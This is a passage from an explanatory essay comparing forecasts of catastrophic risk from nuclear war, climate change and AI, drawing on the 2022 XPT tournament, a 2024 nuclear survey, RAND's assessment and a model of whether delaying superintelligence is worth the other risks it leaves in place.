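Ord's figures are his own judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. A larger set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that the tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events in the near future. Participants worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

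*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about a smaller disaster. The table gives the median answers, with superforecasters first and experts in the relevant field second.

| Estimate | What counts | Period | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity's long-term potential destroyed | Next 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
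| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 4% / 8% | 2.1% / 12% |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.07% / 0.55% | 0.4% / 3% |
| 2024 survey | Over 10 million people die within five years | By 2045 | 1% / 5% | – |

Ord also gave climate change a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

Much of the variation between the estimates comes from how they define a catastrophe. A tenth of humanity is now about 820 million people, roughly 80 times the threshold in the 2024 survey. Ord's nuclear figure is low because he expects humanity to recover from most nuclear wars.

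Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave only a 1 per cent chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. Any war that killed 820 million people would also kill 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be more likely. The first forecast covers five more years, but that is too little to explain the gap. The two groups had different members, and the first made its forecasts in the year Russia invaded Ukraine.

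The tournament's forecasts can also be used to test the formula for independent risks. The superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were 4 per cent for nuclear weapons, 2.13 for AI, 1.8 for natural and engineered diseases together and 0.05 for natural disasters such as asteroids. Combined as independent risks, these give 7.8 per cent. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median estimate of 9 per cent for a catastrophe from any cause. The difference could reflect other dangers, including climate change, but medians from separate questions need not add up even when every forecaster is consistent.

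The US Congress asked for an official assessment of such risks over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), gives a probability only where the researchers thought it feasible. It reports that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from "negligible to greater than 80%". It puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming below 1 per cent, and considers 2°C likely and catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. It gives no figure for AI because the likelihood is deeply uncertain and depends on human decisions. It does conclude that AI amplifies the risks of nuclear war and climate change.

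Willis and colleagues also define catastrophe more broadly than the forecasters do. Besides deaths, they consider damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of people's ability to live healthy lives and control their surroundings. A disaster that killed relatively few people but ended organised government could count. They chose not to rank the dangers by probability, because the evidence for an asteroid strike is so different from the evidence for an AI disaster that a single scale would be more misleading than informative. That warning applies to the table above, but officials with a limited budget still have to compare the dangers.

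### How much forecasters disagree

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of experts gave answers between 1 and 18.5 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

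Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument in the tournament, neither experts nor superforecasters had substantially changed the other group's views.

Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. But people who did better on these short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the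 long-term risks than those who did worse.

### Forecasts of the links

Williams and colleagues came closest to measuring the links, because they asked how the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would change if certain other events happened. The median expert gave China a 25 per cent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the nuclear risk by 2.3. Starting from a 5 per cent overall risk, an invasion would raise it to 11.5 per cent. Rearranging the conditional formula gives the risk without one:

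(0.05 − 0.25 × 0.115) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.8 per cent

This reconstruction is rough because it combines medians from different questions. The 2.3 also reflects more than the effect of an invasion itself. Forecasters who learned of an invasion would infer that relations between China and the United States had already become very bad, and they would raise their estimates partly for that reason.

People find such questions hard. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't, so it must lie between them. Of the 151 participants, 50 gave at least one answer that broke this rule or contradicted their own written explanation, and Williams and colleagues left those answers out.

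A second round of questions covered only the causal effects of policies. Under one policy, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) and would suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 per cent. If the policy's only effect were to remove all the danger from AI in NC3, these answers would mean that AI in NC3 was raising the total risk by 25 or 8 per cent. The true contribution could be larger, because the policy would leave some of AI's dangers in place, or smaller, because an agreement might also improve relations between the five governments.

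The median expert would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, although some would raise it and others would lower it.

*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked professional forecasters about an earlier step, whether neural networks would become an essential part of NC3. The median forecasts were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China by 2028, but an event counted only if the public learned of it by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70 per cent chance of adopting the technology and a 15 per cent chance that anyone would reveal it, for a combined chance of 10.5 per cent. The published figures can therefore be much lower than the forecasters' estimates of actual use. The figures also don't include the chance of war if a country adopts the technology, which the conditional formula needs.

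### Risks that build up and risks that come once

Some dangers persist from year to year. Nuclear war could happen in any year that nuclear weapons exist, so the chance that it happens eventually keeps growing. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to a frequent flyer with a 1 in 100 chance of a long delay on each flight, who will probably have at least one in 100 flights. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of a catastrophe within *t* years is:

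1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

Over the 76 years from 2024 to 2100, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent produces a total risk of 7 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 per cent produces a total of 53 per cent, and 2.1 per cent produces 80 per cent. Much of the wide range that Willis and colleagues report could therefore come from disagreement over whether the yearly risk is near zero or about 2 per cent.

Other dangers are concentrated in a short transition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these *step risks*, and calls the ones that build up over time *state risks*. Building the first superintelligence could be a step risk. Any catastrophe would probably come soon afterwards, and the danger might largely be over if the transition went well. Waiting doesn't increase a step risk, and can reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

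Climate change fits neither category neatly. The yearly risk of catastrophe is probably very small now and will grow as carbon dioxide accumulates, so a short wait adds less risk than it would if the risk were spread evenly over the century.

### Is it worth delaying advanced AI?

Delaying advanced AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but nuclear and climate risks would continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs these two effects against each other. It assumes that a safe superintelligence could end the other risks.

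Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if it arrives now, *d* the amount by which one more year of safety research lowers that chance, and *r* the existential risk from everything else during the year. Humanity's chance of surviving is 1 − a if superintelligence arrives now, and (1 − r)(1 − a + d) if it arrives a year later. Waiting is better if:

(1 − r)(1 − a + d) > 1 − a

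When *r* and *d* are small, this is very nearly:

d > r × (1 − a)

The last factor is needed because a nuclear war during the delay doesn't affect survival if AI would have destroyed humanity anyway.

McAleese guesses that *a* was 50 per cent in 2022 and that each year of research lowers it by one percentage point. He uses Ord's figures to estimate the yearly risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, and natural dangers including pandemics at 0.003 per cent. Research would then need to lower AI risk by only 0.0015 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If research lowers AI risk as fast as McAleese guesses, the other dangers would have to reach about 2 per cent a year before hurrying made sense.

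The experts' 5 per cent chance of 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 works out at 0.24 per cent a year. With that figure, research would have to lower AI risk by 0.12 percentage points a year. This comparison favours the case for hurrying, because it assumes that a war that kills 10 million people is as bad as the permanent loss of humanity's future.

McAleese's assumption that superintelligence would end nuclear risk may be wrong. A more general condition compares the yearly risk while people wait with the yearly risk after superintelligence arrives:

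d > (risk while waiting − risk afterwards) × (1 − a)

The table uses invented yearly risks and an *a* of 50 per cent.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Yearly risk afterwards | Yearly fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.10 points |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | Any fall |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | None |
| 0.6% | 0% | 0.30 points |

If superintelligence doubled the yearly nuclear risk, perhaps by threatening countries' ability to retaliate, waiting would be better even if safety research achieved nothing. In the last row, AI already in use or fear of a rival's progress instead triples the danger during the wait. Waiting is then less attractive, but would still be worthwhile at McAleese's rate of safety progress.

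The risk also depends on how governments bring about the delay. An agreement between the United States and China might lower the nuclear risk while they waited, but sabotage or a preventive war could raise it. A one-time 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from enforcing the delay would cancel the benefit of a year of research at McAleese's rate.

The case for waiting also weakens over time if researchers solve the easier problems first. If AI risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every ten years, the best delay is about 40 years when other risks are 0.2 per cent a year, and about 100 years when they are 0.003 per cent, McAleese's figure.

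McAleese thinks the strongest argument for hurrying is that a safe superintelligence could help people handle other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Ord's figures give these technologies a combined risk of about 8 per cent this century, or less than 0.1 per cent a year if spread evenly. That would justify hurrying only if progress on AI safety were very slow or the dangerous technologies were about to arrive. McAleese's other worry is harder to answer. If chips keep getting better and cheaper during a delay, more groups will be able to build superintelligence when it ends, including some that take few precautions. The extra year could then make AI more dangerous, which would make *d* negative.

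The result depends mainly on *d*, which nobody has measured. McAleese calls his figure of one point a year very uncertain. At that rate, solving the safety problem would take about 50 years. Still, the calculation shows that nuclear and climate risks alone are a weak reason to hurry, unless safety research achieves almost nothing or those risks are far higher than Ord believes.

### Why nobody can count the cases

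Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) also points out that politics and technology, including AI, have changed greatly since the Cold War. Some tournament forecasters used the *rule of three*, by which the yearly risk of something that has not happened in *n* years is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. After 81 years without nuclear weapons being used in war, that limit is 3.7 per cent, which rules out almost none of the expert estimates.

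Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. Those who included Hiroshima and Nagasaki had one or two cases in 77 years, while those who counted only catastrophes on the tournament's scale had none. One team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate tenfold or more.

Past surveys offer few clear lessons. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the forecast implied an 80 per cent chance of that outcome, so this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

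Close calls provide more cases. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war and describes 14 ways one could start. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in war, the yearly risk was about 0.08 per cent, rising to about 0.8 per cent if the chance was 1 in 100. The list can't show which estimate is right, and governments may be keeping other incidents secret.

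AI's effect is harder still to estimate, because it is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it, and nobody can observe both for the same decade. The record of modern AI in military use is also very short. Three years without a nuclear war would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the yearly risk was below 63 per cent.

In the opening example, the risk of war without an AI crisis is 2 per cent. If the chance of a crisis is between 1 and 30 per cent, and the chance that it leads to war is between 3 and 30 per cent, AI adds between 0.01 and 8.4 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. Governments could narrow the range for the chance of a crisis by recording and publishing cases in which AI contributed to a military close call, as it did with the Chinese ship in 2026. The chance that a crisis leads to war would remain a matter of judgement, because no such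 crisis has yet ended in nuclear war.
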